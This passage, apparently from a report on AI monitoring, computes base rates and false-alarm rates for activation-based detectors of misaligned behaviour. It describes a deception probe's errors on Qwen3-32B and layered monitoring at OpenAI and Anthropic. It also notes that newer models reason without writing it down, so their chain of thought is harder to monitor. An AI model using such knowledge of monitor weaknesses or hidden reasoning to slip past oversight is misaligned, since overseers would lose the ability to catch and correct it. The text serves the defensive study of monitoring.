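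Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half the flags to be correct. If conflicts were as rare as answer thrashing was in the training of Claude Mythos Preview (about one in 10,000), only about one in 550 flags from the same detector would be correct.

A second detector with the same error rates would remove most of the false flags if its errors were independent of the first one's. It would keep 81 of the 90 true flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if both detectors responded to the same alarming vocabulary, most of the false flags would remain.

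The false-alarm rate also depends on the replies being checked. For example, the deception probe on Qwen3-32B gave far more false alarms on censored topics than on ordinary chat. A rate measured on ordinary chat may therefore greatly underestimate the rate on refusals.

### How developers use internal readings now

Developers already use activation-based monitors, mainly to look for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. The later layers are useful because, as in the base-rate example, most flags may be false and need checking.

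Anthropic is also putting more effort into such monitors. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models increasingly reason without writing it down, which makes their outputs and written reasoning less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
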